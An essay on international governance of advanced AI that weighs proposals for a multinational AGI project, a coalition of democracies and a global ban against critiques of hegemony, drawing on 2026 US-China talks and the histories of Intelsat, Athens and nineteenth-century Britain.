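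The two-thirds rule might not stop the United States from acting alone either. The other founders would own 15 percent of the shares and countries in good standing 10 percent. The remaining 23 percent would be for sale, and companies could buy them without voting rights. If companies bought them all and only voting shares counted, the United States would have 52 votes out of 77, or 67.5 percent, enough to pass the threshold alone. It would then need only the founders' agreement, a condition that appears in MacAskill's proposal but not in the draft treaty he attaches. This looks like an oversight that drafters could easily fix, and MacAskill expects many of his details to be wrong.

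MacAskill also proposes physical safeguards. The leaders of every founding member would have switches to shut down the data centres, half of which would be in the United States. The model weights would be encrypted in pieces, and two-thirds of the founders would have to agree to unlock them. These safeguards would matter more than the voting rules if the United States tried to take over the project, though MacAskill concedes that it might not accept the switches. He accepts an American majority because he doubts that the United States would join with less. He has become more hesitant about the proposal because he now thinks that an intelligence explosion might be fairly muted and that ordinary commercial incentives might solve alignment.

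### The precedent of Intelsat

MacAskill modelled his plan on Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global system of communications satellites. As Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) recounts, the United States was behind the Soviet Union in the space race but well ahead in this technology, and could have built the system alone. But it wanted to win over developing countries, which would have been harder with a purely American system, and to prevent a monopoly by the telephone company AT&T, whose network would have served mainly rich countries. Congress set up a company, Comsat, for the purpose in 1962. Two years later the United States signed interim agreements with European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia.

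The United States started with about 60 percent of the votes, because votes were allocated by telephone traffic, and a 17 percent cap on newcomers' combined share kept it just above half. But it still needed partners. The 1964 *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System*, in the UK Treaty Series (1966), required the largest member's votes plus another 12.5 for fourteen kinds of decision, including the type of satellite and the budget. Canada, Japan and Australia had only 8.5 between them, so at least some Europeans had to agree. If a deadlock lasted sixty days, the requirement fell to 8.5 for certain decisions, so that Europe could not block them indefinitely. The governing committee could meet only if members with 8.5 votes beyond the largest member's were present. In practice, it made most decisions unanimously.

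The interim agreement also obliged the United States to call a conference on permanent terms, which the parties hoped would take effect by January 1970. The United States kept this commitment, though the definitive agreements didn't come into force until February 1973. They ended the American voting majority by capping the country's vote at 40 percent, and they moved management of the system from Comsat to Intelsat itself.

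This is good evidence that the United States can share control of a strategically important technology, and do so quickly. Its allies also have more bargaining power over AI than they had over satellites. In the 1960s, European governments considered threatening to build a rival satellite system but realised that they couldn't. Today, the most advanced chips depend on machines from the Dutch company ASML and factories run by the Taiwanese company TSMC. But this power may not last, because it would shrink if the United States built its own chip industry or acquired enough chips to develop transformative AI. Allies would need to strike a deal before then.

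The analogy is weakest on the most important point, which is whether the United States would be willing to give up influence. In 1964, people expected the American lead to shrink, so the United States was trading away influence it would probably have lost anyway. Forethought acknowledges that the United States may be less willing to make this trade if its dominance grows over time, as it might with AI. The American military also kept its own satellites, while an AGI that did civilian research could probably do military research as well. Finally, owning a communications satellite did not enable a country to ignore its partners, as controlling AGI might.

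Interim terms can also remain in force past their deadline. The 1964 agreement stayed in force until a new one replaced it, so the leading state lost nothing from delay. MacAskill's draft sets a deadline of five years after AGI or 2045, whichever comes first, but no penalty for missing it. *How to make the future better* suggests a stronger device, a clause requiring members to reauthorise the institution after a set period. The leader would then need their consent to continue, although it could proceed without that consent if it already had a decisive advantage.

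Intelsat's members were not all democracies. The parties listed in the United Nations Treaty Series' *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1981) include Franco's Spain, apartheid South Africa, Syria and Iran. China joined in August 1977, eight months after Taiwan's withdrawal took effect. Broad membership was fairly safe because members could use the satellites without being able to build them. By contrast, having access to an AI system's weights is nearly the same as having the system. A commenter on *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* thought it would be hard or impossible for a joint project to stop the technology spreading, and that this alone might make the project undesirable. MacAskill would rely on very strong security and on splitting up the weights, but agrees that more participants could make secrets harder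 to keep.

### A coalition to win the race

MacAskill wants a coalition mainly so that its members can restrain one another, whereas Dario Amodei has wanted one mainly to keep democracies ahead of dictatorships. In his 2024 essay Machines of Loving Grace, he proposed that democracies secure the supply of chips, build AI quickly, and keep chips and chipmaking equipment from their adversaries. They would use their lead to gain military superiority, while sharing the benefits of AI with a growing circle of countries that supported them. He hoped this could lead to "an eternal 1991", a lasting version of the moment when the Soviet Union collapsed and liberal democracy seemed to have won.

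Arena Magazine's *Life, Liberty, and Superintelligence*, a generally friendly review, calls this plan badly underspecified. Military superiority would require new weapons as well as software, and the Pentagon might be too slow to buy them. China would also react to an open plan for lasting American hegemony, possibly by going to war.

Amodei later argued in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) that democracies should arm themselves with AI but must not use it for mass surveillance or propaganda against their own citizens. That June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he called for governments to have the power to block dangerous models after independent testing. In *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, a critique for the Toda Peace Institute, Ryan (2026) describes this proposal as a marked change, because Anthropic and its peers had previously argued mainly for transparency.

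The newer proposal keeps the coalition and adds regulation to its work. Members would coordinate their rules, share chips with trusted partners and restrict adversaries' access to them. They would seek universal participation only in the longer term. Regulation conflicts somewhat with keeping the lead, because testing and delaying its own models would shrink the coalition's advantage. The coalition could be careful and still stay ahead only if the chip restrictions slowed its rivals.

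### The countries outside

Jordan Ryan's main objection is that the dangers Amodei describes, such as an engineered disease or an AI that escaped human control, do not stop at the coalition's borders. To prevent them, inspectors must be able to work wherever the risks arise, including in countries the coalition does not trust. Those countries are unlikely to accept inspections under rules they had no part in writing. Ryan takes the nuclear non-proliferation regime as his precedent. He wants the United Nations General Assembly to start work on verifying what AI developers do, and he would give the power to restrict the most dangerous systems to a body with broader legitimacy than any coalition.

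Ryan concedes that inspections of this kind have a poor record. Negotiators spent a decade on a way to verify the ban on biological weapons, and the talks collapsed in 2001 when the United States rejected the draft. He takes this as a reason to start early, though a supporter of the coalition could equally conclude that it shouldn't wait for everyone. MacAskill thinks a project led by the United Nations would be more legitimate but less feasible, with more concessions to authoritarian governments and a risk of stalemate in the Security Council. He calls his own choice of founders unjust to most of the world's population, but thinks the realistic alternative may be one country making all the decisions.

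His plan includes terms meant to bring rivals in. China would be invited to join after the founders, and even a country that stayed outside would receive shares, trade and access to some AI systems if it stopped training its own frontier models. But Ryan's objection applies to these terms too. If China bought all the shares on sale, it would have 23 percent, plus a small part of the 10 percent set aside for countries in good standing. Blocking a major decision takes more than a third, so China would be giving up its own frontier AI for a stake too small to block one without help from other members.

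## The case against any hegemon

Sharing the votes among nine democracies would change little for people in Brazil or Kenya, who would still live under a power that others controlled. Opponents of every form of hegemony make three independent objections. They say that even a kind hegemon would be a master, that states can cooperate without one, and that the most likely candidate is unfit or the contest to become hegemon is too dangerous.

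### Living under a kind master

The philosopher Philip Pettit argues in *Republicanism* (1997) that to be free is to have no master. He thinks a slave is unfree even if his master is good-natured and never interferes with him, because the master could change his mind tomorrow and nothing would stop him. The slave therefore has to watch the master's moods and keep him happy. Pettit calls this domination, which means being subject to a power that can interfere at will, even if it chooses not to.

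Pettit also thinks that interference is not always domination, because domination depends on who controls the power to interfere. Someone who is trying to drink less might give a friend the key to the drinks cupboard and ask the friend to return it only at a day's notice. If the drinker asks for the key that evening and the friend refuses, the friend interferes, but on terms the drinker set and can change.

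In *A Republican Law of Peoples* (2010), Pettit extended this account to relations among peoples. He wants each people to have a state that represents it and is not at the mercy of another state, a multinational company or an international body. To achieve this, he looks to international organisations in which governments have to give one another reasons they can all accept, and to weaker states acting together, rather than to a world government.

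Suppose a leading state protects Ghana's borders, pays for its vaccines and asks for nothing. If the leader could withdraw all this after a vote it disliked, Ghana's ministers would consider its reaction before every vote. The leader would not have to threaten anyone, and might not notice its influence. Ghana would be richer and safer but less self-governing. The leader's constitution would not solve this, since its courts and elections give control to its own citizens, not Ghana's. Ghana's agreement would not solve it either if Ghana could never leave, because agreeing to the leader's power would not remove it.

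The objection that a hegemon could dominate other states would apply equally to China or to a coalition of democracies. But great powers already dominate weak states. Germany and the Soviet Union divided Poland in 1939, and Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. If a hegemon prevented such attacks, weak states would be exposed to domination by one power instead of several, and that power might treat them less harshly.

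Counting masters is a little misleading, though, because rivals can partly cancel each other out. In July 1956 the United States withdrew its offer to help pay for Egypt's Aswan High Dam, and the Soviet Union later financed much of it. Under a single hegemon, Egypt would have had no other power to ask. But in the autumn of 1956 Soviet troops crushed an uprising in Hungary, and no other power intervened. Rivalry seems to help countries that the great powers compete over much more than it helps countries inside one power's sphere.

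The domination objection is strongest against a hegemon with a decisive and permanent advantage, because other states could not turn to a rival. It is weaker if they could refuse or abandon the hegemon's leadership. On Pettit's account, a hegemon would not dominate other states if they had real control over how it used its power, but it would then have given up much of what made it a hegemon.

### Cooperation without a leader

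In *After Hegemony* (1984), the political scientist Robert Keohane accepted that states are self-interested and have no government above them. But he thought agreements often fail simply because governments can't tell whether others are complying, and because negotiating every deal from scratch is a lot of work. International institutions help with both problems. They define what counts as cheating and collect information. They also have the same governments negotiate with each other repeatedly, so a state that cheats on one issue may be punished on another.

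Suppose two states each gain 3 a year while both keep an agreement. A state that cheats gains 5 a year until the other finds out, after which the agreement collapses and each gains 1 a year. Over ten years, keeping the agreement brings a state 30. Cheating from the start brings 42 if the other side takes eight years to notice, but only 14 if it notices after one. If inspectors shortened the delay from eight years to one, even a selfish government would do better by keeping the agreement, with no army needed to enforce it.

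One of Keohane's cases was the International Energy Agency, which oil-importing countries founded in 1974 after an embargo by Arab producers. The agency did little good in 1979, when the Iranian revolution cut supplies and importers scrambled to buy oil, driving up the price. In 1980, war between Iran and Iraq cut supplies again. This time the agency urged governments and companies to use their stocks instead of buying, and Keohane thought this helped prevent another panic. Stocks were also unusually high that year, so it is hard to know how much credit the agency deserves.

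The United States had led the effort to create the agency, and Keohane agreed that American dominance had made the post-war institutions easier to build. He claimed that such institutions can outlast that dominance. This is less encouraging for AI, because governments have not yet built most of the institutions they would need.

Duncan Snidal raised a different objection in *The Limits of Hegemonic Stability Theory* (1985), arguing that a small group of states can do what, according to the theory, only a hegemon can. In the earlier example, a public good costs 100 and is worth 300 to the world. A state with 25 percent of world output would gain only 75, so it won't pay for the good alone. Two such states together gain 150, so if each pays 50, each comes out 25 ahead. Neither can leave the other to pay, because the other would then refuse too.

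A third state of the same size makes the group richer but may make the bargain harder. Any two of the three could now afford the good, so each has a reason to hold back and hope to get its benefit of 75 without paying. Snidal argues that a few large states can watch one another and bargain over who pays, which thousands of individuals could not do.

The United States has about a quarter of world output at market exchange rates and China about a sixth. In the example they would gain 75 and 50, or 125 together. If the United States paid 60 and China 40, each would gain more than it paid. So they could already supply some goods together that neither would supply alone.

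Snidal also pointed out that a state strong enough to supply order is often strong enough to make others pay for it. Suppose a public good costs 100 and is worth 150 to a hegemon with half of world output and 150 to all other countries together. If the hegemon collects the whole cost from the others, they are still 50 better off than without the good. If it collects 200, they are 50 worse off and the hegemon is 250 better off. So other countries do not necessarily benefit from a hegemon's rule just because it supplies public goods.

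Supporters of hegemony have two good replies. First, the United States and China might refuse a bargain that benefits both, because each worries about what the other would do with its gains. Second, AI might prevent the later punishment of cheaters that makes Keohane's agreements work. If one year of secret progress gave a cheater a permanent lead, it could keep gaining 5 a year after being caught, for a total of 50 over the decade, compared with 30 for honesty. Inspectors would have to catch the cheating before the lead became decisive, perhaps within months. Keohane's argument is therefore much stronger for problems like disease control, where a year of cheating doesn't give a permanent lead, than for limits on the most advanced AI.

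### Who might win, and what the contest might cost

Robert Wright, an American journalist, questions whether the United States should have this kind of power. In an early 2026 issue of his newsletter Nonzero, he accepts for the sake of argument that China's authoritarian system makes a Chinese victory worrying, then asks why an American victory shouldn't be worrying too. He compares how the two countries treat other countries, and in particular whether they obey the United Nations Charter's ban on attacking them. People usually compare how the two govern themselves.

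By that standard, Wright thinks the United States does badly. He cites a series of illegal US attacks, from Grenada in 1983 to Venezuela in January 2026, and says that China has not launched an assault on a sovereign country since it invaded Vietnam in 1979. He imagines a visitor from space who has watched both countries for fifty years and has to guess which would do more damage if it suddenly gained worldwide hegemony. He doubts that the visitor would obviously pick China.

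Wright's account of China is too generous. Chinese forces killed 64 Vietnamese in a clash over a reef in the Spratly Islands in 1988, and 20 Indian soldiers died in a border fight with Chinese troops in 2020. China was much weaker than the United States for most of the period and had few means of fighting far from home, so its restraint is weak evidence of what it would do without rivals. The American record is more informative, because the United States has been far stronger than anyone else for much of that time. That record is a reason to doubt the United States as a hegemon, but only a weak reason to trust China. Wright doesn't claim that a Chinese lead would be comforting. He wants the two countries to negotiate, partly because the side losing a race might take extreme measures to avoid subjugation.

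Other critics attack what Aschenbrenner calls "AGI realism", the view that superintelligence is a matter of national security and that America must lead. They argue that technological superiority often fails to produce political control. The American economy was more than a thousand times larger than Afghanistan's, yet the United States withdrew in 2021 and the Taliban returned to power. In most wars, governments use only part of their strength. Aschenbrenner could answer that robot soldiers and cheap weapons would change this by reducing the casualties and expense that had made American voters tired of the war.

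The critics also doubt that a military lead would be enough to make other countries comply. Even in the 1990s, when the United States had no serious rival, it could not persuade India and Pakistan to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty or stop them from testing nuclear weapons in 1998. If a leader in AI had the same difficulty, it might resort to threats. Rivals who expected this would have more reason to arm, form alliances or sabotage the leading project. The critics warn that governments may help create the race they fear by describing all AI progress as a security threat.

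In July 2026 the law professors Aslı Bâli and Samuel Moyn argued in The Guardian that a multipolar world might keep the peace better than the American-led order had. They reasoned that whenever one power claims an exception to the limits on coercion, its rivals can claim it too. The Washington Examiner's *A multipolar world would be disastrous for international security* (2026) calls this view idealistic and argues that states act in their own interest and will not reliably cooperate unless someone can restrain them.

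Keohane argues that selfish states can cooperate without a hegemon, so self-interest alone doesn't show that one is needed. The stronger worry is that more great powers means more pairs of them that might go to war, with ten pairs among five powers but only one between two. With AI, each power would also be another developer tempted to cut corners on safety.

The safety case for hegemony depends heavily on whether the hegemony lasts. Critics of AGI realism point to the Cold War's false alarms and near misses as evidence that nuclear rivalry is too dangerous to repeat. To use invented figures, a 1 percent risk of catastrophe each year adds up to about 63 percent over a century. A supporter of hegemony can use the same arithmetic to argue that a contest for dominance with a 20 percent risk of catastrophe would be much safer than a century of rivalry, if it ended the rivalry for good. But if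 the hegemony lasted only thirty years and rivalry then resumed for seventy, the total risk would be about 60 percent, almost as high as if the contest had never happened.

A single dominant state may make a world war less likely without making small countries much safer, because it can go to war with them itself. The political scientist Nuno Monteiro calculated in 2011 that the United States had been at war for 13 of the 22 years since the Cold War ended. None of those wars was against another great power.

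### What opponents want instead

Some opponents of hegemony would give the United Nations the main role, as Jordan Ryan proposes for inspections. This answers the domination objection best, since every country would have a say. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts on AI and a regular dialogue among governments, but neither can give orders to developers. The Security Council can impose binding measures, but the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France can each veto them. Unless governments changed the veto, each of these five countries could block any measure against itself.

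Another proposal is to stop anyone from building superintelligence, at least for now, so that no state could use it to become hegemon. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about human extinction from AI, published a draft agreement to do this in November 2025. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, roughly a twentieth of outside estimates for OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023. Owners of more than about 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or their equivalent, would have to put them in monitored facilities. Sixteen such chips running at 40 percent of their peak speed would need about five years to reach the training limit, so a small hidden cluster would not be very dangerous at first. Better algorithms could make it more dangerous, so the draft also restricts some research.

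In November 2026 Representative Yassamin Ansari called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. But someone would have to enforce a worldwide ban. The institute wants the United States and China to lead, and if they could inspect and punish everyone else, smaller countries might become subordinate to both. That power would at least be limited to chips and research, rather than one that could extend to everything.

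Finally, the United States and China could accept that neither will dominate, and negotiate a balance of power. They could agree on which military uses of AI to avoid, how far each may go without alarming the other, and how to check that both comply. Other countries would keep some freedom to choose between the two. But the balance could fail if one side suddenly pulled ahead, and the two might make deals that harm everyone else.

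### China's stated position

China officially opposes hegemony by any state, including itself. Its constitution commits it to oppose "hegemonism", and in 2022 Xi Jinping told the Communist Party's congress that China would never seek hegemony or expansion, whatever stage of development it reached. According to VOV's *Trung Quốc lại kêu gọi Mỹ tăng cường hợp tác AI* (2026), Foreign Minister Wang Yi told American visitors in November 2026 that China is not the United States and will not become another one. He called for more cooperation on AI and objected to treating too many issues as security matters.

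China's Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 says all countries should have equal rights to develop and use AI, whatever their size or political system. It opposes exclusive blocs and supports governance through the United Nations. In 2025 China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization and offered to host it in Shanghai.

These positions suit a country that is behind in advanced chips and wants to end American restrictions on them, so they are weak evidence of what China would do if it were ahead. The Chinese word for hegemony, *baquan*, suggests rule by force, so a Chinese government could lead the international order with other countries' consent and still say that it had kept its promise not to seek hegemony. China's neighbours also have reason to be sceptical of that promise, since China rejected an international tribunal's 2016 ruling against its claims in the South China Sea.

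### What came of the US–China talks

China and the United States began formal talks on AI in September 2026, as part of their trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). On 25 September, at the end of Xi's visit to Washington, the White House announced a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, using the Trump administration's preferred name for AI. The two governments also agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other and scheduled their next exchange for November. But before the summit Trump had said he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is", according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026).

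Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, was more ambitious on 10 November. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen nine days later, and the next day Bessent said they had agreed that a human should always be involved in launching major military operations. Xi's 2024 pledge with President Biden covered only decisions to use nuclear weapons.

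The pledge is also very loose. VOA notes that no written statement from the talks includes it. Neither government has explained how it would work or be monitored, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that the two governments still have to decide which operations count as major. A commander who approves a machine's recommendation in two seconds might satisfy the pledge as Bessent described it. China's account is vaguer still. In Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi calls for coordination on AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control.

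Trump also announced that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" on AI. This was a real change of tone, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) points out that he gave no details of their content or timing. He had said earlier in the trip that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology.

Neither side has agreed to limit how powerful its AI becomes, so none of this amounts to a negotiated balance. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on Chinese access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*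 (2026), Bessent still describes an American lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. The two presidents plan to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

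## Athens and Britain as leaders of an order

Nobody has seen a hegemon created by AI, so both sides of the argument rely on older ones. Athens in the fifth century BC and Britain in the nineteenth are useful cases because each led other states while its own rulers faced limits at home. Athenian generals had to win election every year, and juries could fine or exile them. British ministers needed a majority in Parliament. If such limits make a state a generous leader, Athens and Britain should show some sign of it.

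### How an alliance became an empire

In 478 BC, a year after the Greeks drove back a Persian invasion, the Greek cities around the Aegean asked Athens to lead them in continuing the war. The members met and kept their money on the island of Delos, so historians call the alliance the Delian League. Each city had a vote and contributed either warships or money. The first assessment came to 460 talents a year, about 12 tonnes of silver.

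The main account of the league is the *History of the Peloponnesian War* by Thucydides, an Athenian general who wrote much of it in exile. The league's fleet kept Persia out of the Aegean, which protected every Greek city there whether or not it had paid. Some early campaigns also brought gains to Athens that it did not share. Thucydides records that the Athenians captured Scyros, enslaved its people and colonised the island. Plutarch, a biographer writing some five centuries later, says the islanders were pirates. If he is right, the expedition both made the sea safer for everyone and gave Athens new land.

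Around 470 BC the island of Naxos left the league, and Athens besieged it until it came back. Thucydides calls this the first time Athens broke the league's terms by subjugating an ally, and says it then did the same to the others one by one. Allies revolted mainly over arrears of money or ships, which he says the Athenians were "very severe and exacting" in collecting. Athens had some reason to enforce these contributions, because a city that stopped paying was still protected from Persia at the others' expense, and a hegemon is expected to make free riders contribute. But once Athens also punished cities for leaving, membership was no longer voluntary.

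The allies' switch from supplying ships to paying money mattered as much as the sieges. Suppose Athens had 100 warships and its allies had 100 between them. If the allies paid money instead and Athens used it to build 100 more ships, the fleet facing Persia would still have 200. But in a general revolt, Athens would now have 200 ships and the allies none, whereas before each side would have had 100. Many allies chose to pay because they disliked serving far from home. Thucydides also says that Athens gradually took its allies' ships away and imposed payments on all except Chios and Lesbos. Paying may have looked sensible to each city, but the combined payments funded the fleet that Athens used to control them.

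In 454 BC Athens moved the treasury from Delos to its own citadel, possibly because a recent defeat in Egypt had made Delos seem exposed. According to Plutarch, opponents of the Athenian leader Pericles complained that he was spending the allies' money on temples, and he replied that Athens owed the allies no account of it as long as it kept the Persians away. Fighting with Persia largely stopped around 449 BC, but Athens kept collecting tribute.

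### What Athenian democracy did for the allies

The allies had no vote in the Athenian assembly, which now made the decisions that mattered to them. In 427 BC Athens put down a revolt at Mytilene, on Lesbos, and the assembly voted to kill all the city's adult men. Envoys from Mytilene and their Athenian friends got the question reopened the next day. The assembly narrowly reversed itself, and a ship carrying the new decision arrived just in time to stop the massacre. Athens still executed the men it thought most responsible, about a thousand according to the surviving text of Thucydides.

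This is quite good evidence that a democracy can correct a terrible decision quickly, and that foreigners can sometimes influence it by lobbying. But Diodotus, who won the second debate, argued that mercy would serve Athenian interests better, and the Mytileneans lived because enough Athenians agreed with him.

In 416 BC, Athens demanded that Melos, a neutral island that had never joined the league, submit to it. In Thucydides' account of the negotiations, the Athenians say that leaving an island independent would make them look weak to their subjects. Thucydides was in exile by then and probably composed much of the dialogue himself. It is more certain that, after a siege, the Athenians killed the men they captured, enslaved the women and children, and sent 500 settlers to the island.

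Democracy may have made the empire more popular in Athens. The historian Moses Finley argued in 1978 that poor Athenians gained directly from the empire, through pay for rowing in the fleet and land taken from rebellious allies. Because these men could vote, democracy gave more power to people who benefited from the empire.

The historian G. E. M. de Ste. Croix argued in 1954 that Athenian rule was less hated than Thucydides claims, because it protected poor people in the allied cities against their own oligarchs. At Mytilene, for example, once their leaders had given them weapons, the common people demanded food and threatened to surrender the city to Athens. But hungry people might do the same in any siege. The poor could also have preferred Athenian rule to a local oligarchy and still have preferred independence to both.

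Sparta makes the link between government at home and conduct abroad look weaker still. It was far less democratic than Athens and lived off a large population of serfs. Yet in 432 BC its allies voted on whether to go to war, and Thucydides says it took no tribute from them, though it secured their loyalty by setting up oligarchies. After defeating Athens in 404 BC, Sparta no longer had a strong rival. It installed governors in many of the cities it had promised to free and collected tribute, although its constitution had hardly changed.

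A defender of constitutional leadership could fairly object that Athens restrained its officials but not the majority. It had no bill of rights to stop an angry assembly from ordering a massacre. Britain had an independent judiciary and a two-chamber legislature, so it is a better test of a constitutional state, though at the start of the century only a small minority of its people could vote.

### What Britain supplied and what it took

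After Napoleon's defeat in 1815, Britain had by far the strongest navy in the world, and its share of world output was rising. The navy hunted pirates from the Mediterranean to the South China Sea and sold its charts to merchant ships of any country. Parliament voted in 1846 to repeal the Corn Laws, which had kept out foreign grain, and in 1849 it repealed most of the laws that had reserved trade for British ships. London also lent heavily abroad, and by 1914 British investors held around £4 billion overseas by the usual estimate, more than any other country's investors.

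Britain was nonetheless less open to trade than its reputation suggests. The economic historian John Nye found in *Political Economy of Anglo-French Trade, 1689-1899* that British tariffs stayed higher than French ones until the last few decades of the nineteenth century. Douglas Irwin replied in 1993 that most British duties fell on goods such as tea and tobacco, which Britain taxed for revenue and did not produce. Average tariffs can also mislead because a banned product yields no duty and so doesn't raise the average. France banned many foreign textiles until 1860.

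In the same decades Britain opened other markets by force. It went to war with China in 1839 after Chinese officials destroyed British merchants' opium, and the 1842 peace treaty gave it Hong Kong, 21 million silver dollars and access to five ports. It also annexed Sindh in 1843 and the Punjab in 1849. Parliament approved these policies, and nobody in China or India voted in its elections.

Parliament did try to restrain the government. In March 1857 the House of Commons voted 263 to 247 to condemn the government's conduct in a second war with China. Lord Palmerston, the prime minister, called an election on the issue and won a larger majority. The war continued even though the constitution had worked as it should.

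### The campaign against the slave trade

The strongest evidence for the hopeful view is Britain's campaign against the Atlantic slave trade. British ships carried 52 percent of the people slavers transported between 1791 and 1805, and British colonies grew more than half of the world's sugar. Parliament nevertheless banned the trade in 1807, and Britain spent the next sixty years trying to make other countries stop it.

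Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape studied Britain's campaign against the Atlantic slave trade in *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (1999) because they considered it the most expensive moral effort in modern international history. They compared the campaign with the predictions of three established theories of international relations, then traced how Parliament made the main decisions. They estimate that about 5,000 British people died, mostly sailors who caught diseases off West Africa, and that the campaign cost an average of 1.78 percent of national income a year from 1808 to 1867, although the items in their table add up to 1.95 percent.

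| Item | Percent of national income |
|---|---|
| Ships, courts and diplomacy | 0.05 |
| Compensation to slave owners | 0.09 |
| Lost customs revenue | 0.08 |
| Lost slave trade and supplies to slavers | 0.55 |
| Lost exports to West Africa and the West Indies | 0.71 |
| Lost business carrying sugar | 0.23 |
| Higher sugar prices | 0.24 |

Most of the cost was business that Britain gave up. That loss was real, but it's an odd measure of generosity, since more than a quarter of it was business from the slave trade itself. The estimate also depends on a guess about how British trade would have grown otherwise. Ships, courts, diplomacy and compensation together came to 0.14 percent of national income. By comparison, Kaufmann and Pape report that rich countries gave 0.23 percent between 1975 and 1996 in aid that did not have to be spent on the donor's own goods. The compensation went to the slave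 owners rather than to the people they had enslaved.

Their explanation has little to do with Britain's position in the world. The core of the movement was Dissenters, Protestants outside the Church of England such as Quakers, Baptists and Methodists. Many of them believed that God would punish England for slavery. They also saw the planters as part of the corrupt establishment that barred them from universities and public offices, and saw fighting slavery abroad as part of reforming England.

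After the electoral reform of 1832, Dissenters made up about 21 percent of voters. Between 1835 and 1857 the two main parties' shares of the vote differed by only 4 to 16 points, so neither party could safely offend Dissenters. Conservatives had agreed to abolish the slave trade in 1807, before Dissenters had this leverage, partly because abolition made conservatives look responsive and was less threatening than reforming Parliament.

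Opponents tried to end the naval patrols in 1850 and lost. Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025) reports that the economists Gwee and Tan found that ideology explained support in the votes on ending the patrols better than anything else. This fits Kaufmann and Pape's account, though leaders' sincere belief is hard to separate from pressure from below.

The campaign supports the idea that elections can push a leading state to make sacrifices for foreigners, but only if voters who care about those foreigners hold the balance of power. Kaufmann and Pape know of only one clear case, which they picked for being extreme, so it cannot show how often such voters would succeed. A dominant China might suppress piracy for the same commercial reasons as Britain did, but no religious minority could threaten to vote its government out.

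The Dissenters lost even in Britain when cheap sugar was at stake. In 1846 Parliament voted to phase out the higher duties on sugar grown by slaves in Brazil and Cuba. Demand for that sugar rose, and slave exports from West Africa climbed to more than 78,000 people a year, close to the peak of the 1780s. Britain was providing an open market for the sugar while paying for warships to stop some of the slave trade that resulted.

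### The courts that tried slave ships

At first the navy's difficulty was legal. In 1817 a British admiralty judge, Sir William Scott, ruled in the case of the *Louis*, a French slave ship, that the navy could not stop foreign ships in peacetime without their governments' permission. So a British court did protect foreigners, in this case slave traders, against British power.

Britain therefore negotiated treaties that let each side's warships search the other's merchant ships. Many of the treaties also set up Courts of Mixed Commission, which sat in places such as Sierra Leone, Havana and Rio de Janeiro. Britain and its partner each appointed a judge. If the two disagreed, they drew lots to decide which country's arbitrator would settle the case. The court could condemn the ship, have it sold and free the people on board, but only the crew's own government could punish the crew. Under the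 early treaties, a ship fitted with shackles and extra water casks could sail on if it had no captives aboard yet, but later treaties let warships seize it.

*In the Cause of Humanity* (2021) describes the network of treaties against the slave trade as one of the first international treaty regimes, with military force behind a humanitarian rule. The legal scholar Jenny Martinez counted more than 600 cases in the mixed courts and nearly 80,000 people freed. The number freed would be less than 4 percent of the 2.1 million people whom slavers shipped across the Atlantic between 1811 and 1850, although purely British courts freed many others. Some of those freed, especially in Cuba and Brazil, then had to work for years in conditions close to slavery.

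The larger problem was that a slaver whose country had signed a treaty could sail under the flag of one that hadn't, often the United States. Kaufmann and Pape describe how Britain responded with force against some countries but gave way to others. In 1839 Parliament authorised the navy to search Portuguese ships without Portugal's consent, and in 1845 it did the same for Brazilian ships. In 1850 British warships entered Brazilian harbours and burned slave ships, and within months Brazil began to enforce its ban. But Britain suspended its search agreement with France in 1845 after French protests, and it backed down to the United States in 1841 and again in 1858.

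The court's limit held only until Parliament changed the law. After that, Britain respected the sovereignty only of countries strong enough to defend it. The result was still very good. Kaufmann and Pape credit direct British efforts with ending about 80 percent of the slave trade. *Myths and lessons of liberal intervention* draws a more cautious lesson from the campaign, advising liberals to use force sparingly and look for alternatives, while accepting that those won't be easy either.

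### Did concentrated power open trade?

One campaign can't settle whether a hegemon makes the whole world economy more open, as Kindleberger's theory suggests. In an early test in 1976, the political scientist Stephen Krasner divided the years since 1820 into six periods and compared the distribution of power in each with tariffs, the ratio of trade to national income, and how far countries traded mainly within regions. The distribution of power explained trade openness well in three periods (1820 to 1879, 1880 to 1900, and 1945 to 1960), but not fully in the other three. Trade stayed fairly open from 1900 to 1913, for example, while Britain was declining. The conference paper *Regional Power and Trade* (2015) cites Krasner's work as evidence of a causal link and lists several later studies that replicated it, but explaining three of six periods well is a modest success.

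Hegemonic stability theory implies that a hegemon should use its power to make other states cut tariffs. Timothy McKeown (1983), in *Hegemonic stability theory and 19th century tariff levels in Europe*, concluded that Britain's dealings with other European governments were generally inconsistent with the theory. In a history of British commercial policy, he found one clear example of Britain using a threat to influence another country's tariffs. In 1836 it warned Portugal that higher tariffs might make Britain "extremely indifferent" to Portuguese security, but Portugal raised them anyway. McKeown thought that economic ups and downs, and their effect on domestic politics, explained tariffs better. Lacher and Germann (2012), in *Before Hegemony*, list several other scholars who share the complaint that nobody has shown how Britain's economic weight created an open order.

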